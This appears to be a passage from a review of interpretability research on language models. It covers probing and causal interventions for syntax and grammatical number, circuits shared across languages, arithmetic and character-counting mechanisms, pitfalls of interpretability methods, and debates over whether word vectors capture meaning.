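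Wang and colleagues checked whether the probe was only detecting odd sentences by testing it on pairs that are equally grammatical but not equally plausible, such as *The actor won the award* and *The actor won the battle*. Probability identified the more plausible sentence better than the probe did. Probe scores and probabilities had only a weak to moderate rank correlation, between 0.09 and 0.47. The hidden states contain information about probability, since another linear probe could predict it fairly well, but the grammaticality probe mostly detects something other than probability.

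The probe may be detecting something other than grammaticality in a linguist's sense. The two sentences about the actor have the same sequence of parts of speech, so a probe that detected unusual part-of-speech sequences would also fail to separate them. But the probe did better than probability at judging phenomena that depend on more than local sequences, such as the need for a negative with *ever*. The result also gives another reason to doubt that output probabilities reveal everything a model encodes. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information when generating text.

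### Why prediction might produce trees

An informal argument for why a model trained only to predict words should represent syntax is that syntax helps it predict what comes next. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an article that accompanies Hewitt and Manning's paper, illustrates this with *The chef who went to the store was out of food*. A likely next sentence has the chef stocking up and returning to the restaurant. A model that linked *was* to the nearby *store* would instead expect the chef to find no food there and go to another shop. In the sentence's syntax tree, *chef* is one link from *was* and *store* is four links away.

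This explains why a model should link *was* to *chef*, but not why its hidden states should reflect the number of links between every pair of words. To predict the next sentence, the model only has to represent the chef as the one without food. Whether *store* is three or four links from *was* makes no obvious difference.

The theories in earlier sections don't fill this gap. Nava and Wyart derived a tree of kinds from co-occurrence, in which the distance between *bird* and *fish* is fixed. But the syntactic distance between *boys* and *sleep* changes from sentence to sentence, so a table of word pairs can't contain it. The theory of next-word prediction concerns the final hidden states of whole contexts, and doesn't predict how the hidden states of words within a sentence should be arranged.

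The distances might be a by-product of how models combine words. Suppose attention copies part of one word's vector into a linked word's vector, and the layer then adds a component specific to that link. If these components are at right angles to each other, squared distances will count the links, as in the four-coordinate example, even if the model never uses the count. None of these studies tests this idea. Graichen and colleagues conclude more generally that researchers still understand little about why syntactic representations emerge or how models use them.

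Training a model on an artificial language could help decide between the explanations. The language's designers would know every sentence's tree and could make only some links useful for predicting later words. If a probe recovered only the useful links, training the model to predict words would explain the geometry well. If it recovered both kinds equally well, the geometry would need another explanation, perhaps how attention combines words.

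## Whether models use the information that can be read out

A language model uses a piece of information if changing that information inside the model changes the output correspondingly. For example, most models continue *The keys to the cabinet* with *are*. If a model uses the grammatical number in its hidden states, changing *keys* from plural to singular in those states should make *is* more likely than *are*, without changing the topic or producing nonsense.

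Most research on syntax doesn't test this. Only 19% of the papers that Graichen and colleagues reviewed used methods that intervene on the model.

### Three ways to change a hidden state

Suppose that hidden states have only two coordinates. The first is positive for plural nouns and negative for singular ones, and the second holds everything else. The hidden state of *keys* in *The keys to the cabinet* is (2, 5), and that of *key* in *The key to the cabinet* is (−2, 4). (The numbers are invented.) Researchers can intervene on *keys* in three ways:

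1. **Erase a direction.** A probe for number gives the direction *a* = (1, 0). Subtracting everything that lies along it leaves (0, 5), and the model continues its computation from there. If it was using this direction, it should lose its preference for *are* over *is*.
2. **Swap the hidden state.** The researchers run the model on *The key to the cabinet* and save the hidden state of *key*. They then run it on *The keys to the cabinet* and put the saved state, (−2, 4), in place of the original. If the model now prefers *is*, this hidden state helps determine the verb. But the swap also replaces the second coordinate, so number may not be responsible.
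3. **Swap along a direction.** The researchers replace only the part of the hidden state that lies along *a*:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_{\text{keys}}+(a\cdot h_{\text{key}}-a\cdot h_{\text{keys}})\,a$$

This gives (2, 5) − 4 × (1, 0) = (−2, 5), which changes the grammatical number and keeps the rest. Distributed alignment search (DAS) can find a direction without a probe. It starts with a random direction, makes the swap, and adjusts the direction to make *is* more probable. It repeats this over many sentence pairs without changing the model's weights. It can also find a subspace, a set of several directions to swap together.

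A successful swap is more informative than a successful erasure. Many kinds of damage could lead a model to give *is* and *are* similar probabilities, but few would lead it to give the wrong verb a high probability.

Researchers can also replace the hidden state of a word that should not affect the verb. In *the keys to the cabinet are*, *cabinet* is closer to the verb than *keys*, so a model that relied on the nearest noun would wrongly choose a singular verb. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found that replacing the hidden state of such a noun had only a small effect on the verb at every stage of training tested.

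### Erasing grammatical information from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased six properties from BERT's final hidden states by repeatedly deleting directions, much as Lasri and colleagues later did for grammatical number. They then had BERT predict words from what was left. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions instead. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

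| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| part of speech (45 labels) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| part of speech (12 labels) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| type of name, such as person or place | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
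| end of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately probes could read a property from BERT and how much erasing that property harmed word prediction, although six properties are too few to measure this well. Erasing part of speech did much more harm than random deletion. Erasing information about where phrases start did no harm, even though probes could identify these positions with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them in the last one.

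Erasure can also destroy information unrelated to the property. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions leaves only 30. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the erased labels as an extra input and retrained its output layer. Restoring the 45 part-of-speech labels returned accuracy to 92.7%, so the loss of those labels can explain most of the damage. Restoring grammatical relations raised accuracy to only 73.8%, so that erasure must have removed other information too.

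In this experiment, BERT's input included the words it was predicting, which is why its accuracy started at 94%. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.0%. It fell to 6.0% after they erased information about the 45 part-of-speech labels, and to 24.7% after the matching random deletion. BERT therefore seems to use part of speech to predict hidden words as well. For grammatical relations, erasure and random deletion both reduced accuracy to 4.7%, so the test does not show whether BERT uses them.

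If erasing a property has no effect, that is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Erasure removes only what a linear probe can read, so later layers might still use a nonlinear encoding of the property. Later layers can also compensate for damage to earlier ones.

### Comparing directions

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared ways of finding a direction to swap. They built 29 tasks from English sentence pairs, such as *The author near the senators* and *The authors near the senators*, and tested Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They measured the effect of a swap by

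$$\log\left(\frac{p(\textit{are})}{p(\textit{is})}\cdot\frac{p'(\textit{is})}{p'(\textit{are})}\right)$$

where *p* is a verb's probability before the swap and *p′* its probability afterwards. A swap with no effect scores 0. If *are* is nine times as likely as *is* before the swap and *is* nine times as likely as *are* afterwards, the score is log 81, or 4.4.

DAS trains on the model's output, so it might force a change that has nothing to do with grammar. Arora and colleagues adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task to measure this. They replaced the two correct continuations with unrelated words, *dog* and *give*, and subtracted the resulting score from the real one. These are the averages for the largest model:

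| Source of the direction | Effect of the swap | Effect minus control |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| difference between the two groups' averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Swapping activations along a probe's direction changed the odds between the two continuations by a factor of about 30. So for these tasks, the information that probes can extract overlaps with the information that affects the output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) had a much larger effect, but once the control was subtracted, it did worse than the probe. It even found directions that worked in a model with random weights, which has learned no grammar.

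Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, note that the directions that best reveal a concept can differ from those that best change it. If intervening along a probe's direction has a weak effect, that is therefore poor evidence that the model does not use the property, since a nearby direction might have a much stronger effect.

Swaps can also show where information moves. *Any* can follow *No athlete that loved the ministers has landed*, but it can't follow *The athlete that loved the ministers has landed*. In Pythia-1B, the information about the negative moves from *No* to *that* in the early layers, to *has* in the middle layers and to *landed* in the later layers, where the model uses it to predict *any*. Early in training, the information moved more directly to the end of the sentence, and the intermediate steps developed later.

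### A direction for number in English and Spanish

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced grammatical number through Gemma 2B. They used pairs of sentences whose subjects differed in number, such as *executive* and *executives*, with a relative clause between subject and verb. Swapping the subject's hidden state in early layers changed the verb the model predicted. Around layer 13, the information about number reached the last token before the verb, where the model predicts the verb.

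The attention in each layer has several heads, which move information between tokens separately. One head in layer 13 had the largest effect on the verb. The first principal component of its output separated singular from plural subjects, so the head's output encoded the subject's number along a single direction. The next part of the layer, which processes each token separately, contains a neuron that responds to this direction. The neuron raises the scores of plural forms such as *are* and *were* when its value is positive, and those of singular forms such as *is* and *has* when its value is negative.

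The same head was important for Spanish. Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the direction they had found with English sentences and added a multiple of it to the head's output for Spanish sentences with singular subjects. The model switched to plural verbs. Subtracting the direction from sentences with plural subjects made it switch to singular verbs. The model's other top predictions stayed mostly the same.

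An English direction that also works in Spanish is stronger evidence than one trained and tested on the same kind of sentence, because a direction that reflected only quirks of the English examples would be unlikely to transfer. A similar head exists in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, but in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully reversed the Spanish verbs only for plural subjects. Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied only Gemma models and two fairly similar languages.

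Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the question to 29 languages and five families of models. They gave the models prompts such as *Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he*, translated into each language. They then replaced each head's output with the output it had produced for a different pronoun and measured the effect on the verb. This showed which heads were important for each language.

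The maps were most alike among languages whose verbs change with the subject, and less alike when one of the languages compared, such as Chinese, has verbs that don't change. English verbs change only in the third person singular (*he speaks*), and in those cases the English maps were more like those of languages with full conjugations. The shared heads also attended to similar parts of the prompt in different languages.

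These results suggest that models reuse the same components for agreement across languages that require it. But a shared attention head could still write grammatical number along different directions in different languages, and the maps would not show this. Gidi and colleagues also prompted the models explicitly for a conjugation and kept only examples that the models answered correctly, so the findings may not carry over to ordinary sentences.

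### Grammatical features shared across languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that languages share for grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense. They studied Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B in 23 languages. For each concept and language, they trained a probe and picked out the 32 features that most affected its predictions. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

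Deleting the features shared by at least two languages reduced the probes' average accuracy on Llama to 61%, close to chance. But this changed only the probes' input, so it shows only that the probes depended on shared features. To test the model itself, Brinkmann and colleagues amplified a single feature while the model translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed a verb's tense or a noun's number in the translation, usually without affecting the other concepts.

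Changing the features didn't work for every concept. Some features with a large effect on the probes seemed to have much less effect on what the model wrote. Brinkmann and colleagues also had to raise the features well above their normal values, which sometimes made the model repeat a word endlessly. The translations show that a shared feature can control grammar, but they are weaker evidence that it does so at its normal values.

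### Days, months and ordinary addition

The circles of days and months also raise the question of whether a model computes with the shape itself. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as *Two days from Monday is*, intervened on the circles, and concluded that the models use them to work out the answers. (GPT-2 has the circles too, but it can't answer the questions.) A natural hypothesis is that the model starts at *Monday* and moves two steps around the circle.

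Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found instead that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to *February*. They used DAS to find subspaces that carry the month in the question, the number of months to add, and the answer. They scored each subspace by how often swapping it made the model give the answer their hypothesis predicted.

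At the last token of the question, researchers could change the starting month or the number of months almost perfectly just before one step in layer 18. Right after that step, changing the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while changing the answer worked almost every time. The model had therefore combined the two inputs at that step. But probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

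To see what layer 18 produces, Feucht and colleagues swapped hidden states between questions about months and sums such as *6+8=*:

- Moving the result of *6+8=* into a question about months made the model answer *February*, about as reliably as it answers such questions normally.
- Moving the result of *six months after August* into a sum made the model output 14. Predictions of this kind were right in over 60% of cases, counting those where it output the sum plus 100, such as 114. It never output a month.
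- The model kept 9 and 21 apart at this point, although both lead to *September*.

When the model answers questions about months, it represents the sum on circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. These suit decimal arithmetic rather than the calendar, since 9 and 21 would be the same point on a circle of months. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the model's circles on ordinary sums, then used the probes to change its answers about months, days and hours. They had to make the changes ten times stronger than the values in the original hidden states to get this effect, so other information probably contributes to the answer too.

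These results qualify the conclusion of Engels and colleagues without contradicting their experiments. The model has to identify the day in the question, so moving *Monday* to *Tuesday* on the circle should shift the answer by a day whether the model then calculates it by rotation or by addition. Such an intervention shows that the model uses the information stored on the circle, but it can't show that the model uses the circular shape to do the calculation.

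### Counting characters on a curve

There is better evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes with a shape. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how it predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and *tin* makes 46, which fits. Adding a space and *aluminum* makes 51, so the model should start a new line. To get this right, it has to track the line's length in characters, although it receives only tokens.

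A linear probe could predict the number of characters almost perfectly after the first layer, with an R² of 0.985. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation.

Erasing this six-dimensional subspace greatly harmed the model's predictions of line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. The researchers also changed the count at the end of the *aluminum* example by subtracting the average hidden state for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. This changed whether the model started a new line, even when they made the change only within the six dimensions.

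The model then computes how much space is left by comparing the curve for the current character count with a second curve for the line width. Some attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a particular offset. Such a head attends strongly when the count is a certain number of characters below the limit, and several heads with different offsets together give a more precise estimate. The model stores this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a weighted sum is enough to determine whether the word fits.

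Here the researchers can say which operation acts on the curve and why its shape helps. With a straight line, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart, while a separate dimension for each of 150 counts would use too many dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the approach worked partly because they knew which quantity to look for. Finding the curve would be much harder for a concept that is less easy to measure than characters.

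### Pathways the model doesn't normally use

Interventions can put a model into a state that it never reaches when processing text. This is harmless if the difference does not affect later layers, but it can also trigger computations that play no part in the model's normal behaviour.

Suppose a model represents each subject with three coordinates, with *keys* as (1, 0, 1) and *key* as (−1, 0, −1). The first coordinate differs between singular and plural subjects but has no effect on the verb. The second is always zero in ordinary text but would strongly affect the verb if it weren't. The third is the one the model uses. The model chooses *are* if the third coordinate plus twice the second is positive, and *is* if negative.

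Swapping along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) adds (−1, −1, 0) to *keys* and gives (0, −1, 1). The model's score is 1 − 2 = −1, so it chooses *is*. The swap looks completely successful even though it didn't change the coordinate that the model normally uses. It worked by mixing a coordinate that encodes grammatical number with one that is normally dormant. Makelov and colleagues first constructed a case of this kind, and Wu and colleagues disputed how often it happens in practice.

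Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on all the test sentences, including *The keys near the cabinet*, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off and see which successes disappeared.

DAS often found the planted pathways when it was trained on these models. In tests of *he* and *she*, the planted pathways produced most of the effect in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes, excluding the type of pathway that is hardest to detect. For agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but between 47% and 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. A high success rate for a learned subspace is therefore not enough to show that the model normally uses it.

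Checking whether the changed hidden state looks normal didn't help tell planted pathways from real ones. Changes that worked through planted pathways often left the hidden state closer to ordinary ones than changes that worked through real pathways, perhaps because a small change is enough to activate a shortcut. Liu and Chen got better results by rerunning the model while holding each neuron in later layers within its range in ordinary sentences with the same answer. If the effect disappeared, it had depended on abnormal activity.

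In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions failed this test, and none did in Qwen2.5-7B. This is reassuring for the work on agreement, but the test missed almost all the planted cases in which only the combination of values was unusual. It caught at least 80% of the planted cases in which single neurons left their normal range. When Liu and Chen made DAS avoid the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, the test flagged about 30% of the successful agreement interventions.

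In GPT-2, penalising DAS during training for producing unusual activity in later layers also prevented much of the problem. In the tests of *he* and *she*, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. The overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

### Different mechanisms with the same effect

Even when an intervention works through the model's normal computation, its result may fit several accounts of that computation. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can only be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, changing the day in a question can't distinguish a model that rotates a circle from one that adds numbers. Feucht and colleagues told them apart with a swap for which the two accounts predict different results.

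This is easy to overlook because, as Muratore and Mathis point out, the usual score for swaps compares the model's answer with the one a proposed algorithm gives and never checks the algorithm's steps. Flexible methods make the problem worse. Sutter and colleagues proved that researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may transform the hidden states in complicated enough ways. For this reason, Muratore and Mathis allow only linear transformations.

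A survey of this research, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), recommends testing each mechanism on new words, sentence patterns and distracting nouns, which can expose a pathway that works only for one template. The survey concludes that models seem to have reusable mechanisms for some grammar, but that these depend on word frequency and are spread over many parts of the model.

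Researchers can also find different sets of components for the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes 75 circuits for subject-verb agreement in five models. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is enough to perform a task. In each model, the circuits kept on average about 90% or more of the full model's accuracy, but their connections differed. Circuits found with common words and circuits found with rare words differed about as much as circuits found with two random samples of similar words. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from the search and the choice of examples, so a single circuit does not reliably show which connections the model needs.

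## What word vectors capture of word meaning

Grammatical number has an agreed definition, so researchers know what to look for in a vector. "Semantic information" is vaguer and can refer to three different things:

- similarity between words, as when *banana* is closer in meaning to *mango* than to *treaty*
- properties of the things that words name, such as bananas being edible and usually yellow
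- reference, the link between a word and things in the world, which lets someone who knows the word *banana* pick one out of a fruit bowl

A word vector can capture much of one aspect of a word's meaning and little of another, as antonyms show. *Hot* and *cold* can both fill the gap in *The soup is too …*, so the distributional hypothesis predicts that they have similar vectors. Treating them as similar is defensible, since both words describe temperature. But they refer to opposite properties, and similar vectors may capture little of that difference.

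A high cosine similarity between two word vectors doesn't show how the words are related. *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (Grindrod, 2026) lists the nearest neighbours of *horse* among BERT's static vectors. They include its plural *horses* (0.68), other animals such as *dog* (0.43) and *cow* (0.37), and *bike* (0.35), presumably because people ride both. Antonyms such as *small* and *big* can also be close overall, but they may still lie at opposite ends of one direction. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) cites work by Grand and colleagues in which word vectors captured scales such as small to big and safe to dangerous.

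People rarely write down obvious facts, which makes a word's properties harder to learn from text than its similarity to other words. Few people write that a banana is yellow, but they have a reason to mention a green one, so counts of colour words near *banana* can mislead. Its similarity to *mango* is less affected, because the two words still share most of their contexts. A model can also use similarity to infer unstated properties. Even if its training text never mentions that badgers have lungs, the model can treat them as having lungs if the vector for *badger* is like those of other mammals. A correct answer about an obvious property may therefore be an inference from the kind of thing the word names.

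### Predicting properties from vectors

Researchers test word vectors with feature norms, which psychologists collect by asking people to list or rate the properties of things. The McRae norms cover 541 concrete nouns and 2,526 features. The features of *raven*, for example, include being a bird, an animal and a scavenger. The Binder norms contain ratings of about 530 words, from 0 to 6, on dimensions such as *taste* and *bright*. In property inference, researchers train a probe to predict these features from the vectors of some words and test it on others. If the probe succeeds, they usually conclude that the vectors encode the features.

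*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used hidden states from BERT and Llama models to predict how concrete a word is in a given sentence and how strongly people associate it with senses such as vision and hearing. The predictions correlated highly with the average human ratings.

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) wanted to use property inference to study abstraction, such as the relation between *Labradoodle* and *dog*, but concluded in *LLMs Explain't* that the method could not support this use. Most of their evidence comes from *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which predicted three sets of norms (McRae, Buchanan and Binder) from BERT's static vectors. For McRae and Buchanan, the score compares the model's ten highest-ranked features with those that people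 listed, and a perfect score is 1. For Binder, the score is a rank correlation.

| Norms | Real features | Shuffled features | Random numbers | Norms predicted from themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The last column gives the method's ceiling, which is its score when the input is the norms themselves and so contains all the information. The ceiling on McRae is only 0.27, partly because 67% of McRae's features belong to a single word. If only ravens have some feature and *raven* is among the test words, the training data contains no example of that feature. Because the two sets of norms have different ceilings, BERT's scores of 0.25 on McRae and 0.18 on Buchanan don't show that its vectors encode McRae's features better.

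Abdelhalim and colleagues made the shuffled features by giving each word as many features as before, but choosing them at random. They write that these reached "nearly the same scores" as the real features. In their own figures, however, the shuffled features scored less than half as high, so the vectors contain something related to the real features.

In another test, Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each word's categories with random ones, so that a raven might be a fruit and a building. The McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, but it could not have fallen very far, because words in these norms have 13 features on average and the researchers changed only the categories. A separate score for categories would be a better test of their conclusion that the method is insensitive to basic knowledge about meaning.

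Herasimchyk and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from a nonsense version of the Binder norms, in which they replaced each rating with the difference in length between the word and the feature's name. BERT's vectors predicted these numbers with a correlation of 0.71, almost as high as the 0.74 for the real ratings. They suspect that the many tied values are responsible for the high correlation.

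Another possible cause is that the features have much the same order for every word in the nonsense data. The features *taste*, *bright* and *temperature* get 2, 3 and 8 for *dog* and 0, 1 and 6 for *horse*. If the correlation compares the order of features within each word, a model could score well by ignoring the vector and predicting each feature's average for every word. The same problem arises with real ratings if most words score higher on some dimensions than on others. Subtracting each feature's average over all words before scoring would remove this advantage.

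A different measure separates real features from nonsense much better. It is the share of a word's ten nearest neighbours in the norms that remain its neighbours in the predictions. On Binder, the share was 0.56 for the real ratings, 0.30 for the nonsense numbers and 0.19 for shuffled ratings. Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that words similar in the norms also tend to be similar in the vectors, but that this does not show that the vectors encode individual properties. A model can predict that ravens have wings because *raven* is close to *crow* and *owl*, even if nothing in the vector specifically encodes wings. To test for a property itself, researchers need words that differ in that property from otherwise similar words. For flight, they could test whether the vectors separate *penguin* and *ostrich* from other birds.

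Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such artefacts to a brain-imaging experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that predicted social emotions. Méloux and colleagues warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even interventions can produce equally plausible explanations when there is nothing to explain.

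### Which relations have a linear form

Relations between words can also be tested directly. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, studied 40 relations in GloVe, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT. They call a relation linearly encoded if there are two matrices, *L* and *R*, such that

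$$L\,e_1=R\,e_2$$

holds for the vectors of every related pair and for no unrelated pair. This allows more than the constant difference of a word analogy. In practice, they look for matrices that bring the two sides as close together as possible for related pairs while keeping them at least 1 apart for unrelated ones. The error is the average squared distance that remains between the two sides for related pairs.

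| Type of relation | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| inflection, such as singular and plural | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| derivation, such as adding a suffix to make a new word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| facts, such as a country's language or a thing's colour | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| word meaning, such as part and whole | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Within the last group, the part-whole relation had errors above 1 in all three models, while one set of antonyms had an error of about 0.33. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues point out that relations are harder to fit when each word has several partners. For instance, bananas can be yellow or green, and people in many countries speak English.

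Much of this pattern follows from the definition, whatever the vectors contain. Suppose that *banana* is related to both *yellow* and *green*, and *frog* is related to *green* but not *yellow*. An exact encoding would need *L* to map *banana* to the same point that *R* maps *yellow* and *green* to, and *frog* to the same point that *R* maps *green* to. That would put *frog* and *yellow* at the same point, so the encoding would wrongly count them as related.

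The errors of zero are also weaker evidence than they look, because Nedumpozhimana and colleagues measured them on the same pairs they used to fit the matrices. Each derivational relation had between 101 and 202 pairs, and the shortest vectors had 300 numbers, so a matrix could fit a one-to-one relation with zero error even if the vectors were random. Word analogies are better evidence that inflection has a regular form, because the arithmetic involves no fitting.

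The result for antonyms does not resolve the original difficulty of telling antonyms from words with similar meanings. The unrelated pairs were mismatched words from the list of antonyms, such as *hot* and *small*. A fit that separates the pair *hot* and *cold* from these pairs might not separate it from *hot* and *warm*.

### Words with several senses

A word has a single static vector for all its senses, so the vector for *rock* should be similar to those of words for both stone and music. Grindrod found that the nearest neighbours of *rock* among BERT's static vectors include *stone* (0.46), *metal* (0.38), *pop* (0.37), *punk* (0.34) and *boulder* (0.34).

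A static vector can also show that a word has several senses. Grindrod describes a 2019 study by Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, who sorted word senses into 34 classes, such as food and organisation (*apple* has a sense in each). A probe given only a word's static vector could predict with high accuracy whether the word belonged to more than one class.

Hidden states can separate the senses of a word because they mix in information from the surrounding words. The hidden state for *rock*, for example, can include information from *guitar* or *cliff*. This mixing was an obstacle for Abdelhalim and colleagues when they tried to find relations such as the one between *Labradoodle* and *dog* in a model's attention. By the middle layers, a word's hidden state had lost much of its resemblance to its static vector, so attention to the position of *dog* was no longer attention to the word *dog* alone.

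Linguists distinguish homonymy, where unrelated meanings share a form, as with *bank*, from polysemy, where the senses are related, as when *book* means a physical object or the story it contains. In 2020, Nair and colleagues averaged BERT's hidden states for each sense of a word and measured the distances between the averages. These distances correlated with people's judgements of how related the senses were, with homonyms further apart than related senses. Hidden states therefore seem to reflect how closely a word's senses are related, as well as distinguishing between them.

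A word's hidden state can also change when its sense stays the same. BERT, for example, gives *birds* in *Birds fly* a different vector when the sentence follows *London is the capital of England*. Averaging over many sentences, as Nair and colleagues did, reduces such differences. In next-token models, later words can't affect a word's hidden state, so Feng and colleagues trained Llama models further to attend in both directions. The hidden states then contained more information about later words but less about earlier ones. Additional training to produce better sentence vectors largely restored the balance between the two.

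Grindrod proposes a theory of meaning based on how transformers process words. Philosophers disagree about how far context determines what a sentence expresses. For example, if brown leaves are painted green, whether *The leaves are green* is true seems to depend on why someone is asking. Radical contextualists hold that a word's standing meaning is never the right kind of thing to be part of what a sentence expresses. Semantic minimalists hold that it is, and that sentences have literal meanings that depend little on context.

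According to Grindrod, a transformer combines parts of both views. Each word has a fixed vector, which acts as its standing meaning, but attention changes that vector in virtually every sentence. The process is the same for homonyms and for words with related senses. This is odd for homonyms such as *bank* and *rock*, because each has unrelated meanings, with no shared core for the model to modify.

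Grindrod argues, in part, that static vectors and hidden states are the same kind of object because they have the same number of coordinates. This is weak evidence, since the network's design requires the numbers to match whatever the vectors contain. His better evidence is a 2022 experiment in which Suganami and Shinnou used word2vec vectors as a transformer's starting vectors and lost no accuracy in classifying documents. He also assumes that models interpret sentences and that their hidden states hold the interpretation, which critics of language models reject.

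### The argument that form is not enough

The best-known case against it comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They argue that a system trained only on linguistic form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". The argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between a linguistic form and the speaker's communicative intent, which lies outside language.
2. A language model trains only on predicting strings, so it receives only forms.
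3. A learner that receives only one side of a relation cannot learn the relation.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable and listens to two people exchanging messages. It becomes so good at predicting the messages that it can use the word *coconut* correctly. But it has never seen the world the messages describe, so it could not pick out a coconut. Knowing that *coconut* occurs with *palm* doesn't help, because the octopus doesn't know what *palm* refers to either.

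The second premise is true by definition, because Bender and Koller use "language model" only for systems trained on strings. Most current chatbots fall outside this definition, since they also learn from people's ratings of their answers and often from images. The argument still applies to the text-only models studied in most word-vector research. Critics dispute the other two premises.

### Meaning without reference

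Piantadosi and Hill deny that a word gets its meaning from what it refers to. People understand *justice*, which has no visible referent, and *perpetual motion machine*, which can't have any referent. *Morning star* and *evening star* both refer to Venus, but people once used them without knowing that. Reference seems secondary even for words for ordinary objects. A country could make its postage stamps out of glass or track them entirely online, and we would still recognise them as stamps because someone pays for them so that a letter gets delivered.

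They conclude that a word's meaning depends largely on its conceptual role, or how it relates to other concepts. In physics, *f = ma* relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them separately, and most people who use the equation can say little about what forces ultimately are. Text contains many such relations because people's concepts influenced what they wrote. If a model learns that people attach stamps to letters to get them delivered, it has learned part of what *stamp* means.

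Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of conceptual role that matters for some words and not others. They do not claim that models have everything people have, and they agree that the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment lacks some knowledge, such as what a coconut looks like. But they answer a slightly different argument from Bender and Koller's, who define meaning in terms of communicative intent rather than objects. They do suggest that models probably plan in some implicit way, but that claim about internal computation needs its own evidence.

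Another reply is that reference matters, but a speaker can refer to a thing without having had contact with it. We can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because we belong to a community that has used his name since he was alive. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models may similarly inherit reference from the people who wrote their training text. The same overview cites a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split about evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

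### Colour learned from text

Colour is a good test because researchers can measure how similar colours look to people. Orange looks closer to red than to blue, for example, and a text-only model has never seen any of them. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who found that a model trained on text recovered much of the geometry of colour space. So text preserves some information about how colours look, even though few writers try to describe which colours resemble each other.

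Contreras Kallens and Christiansen use the term "distributional paradox" for the wider puzzle of how models without senses or bodies reproduce many facts about human meaning. They tentatively suggest that languages have changed over generations to suit human minds, so the statistics of language now reflect how people perceive and think.

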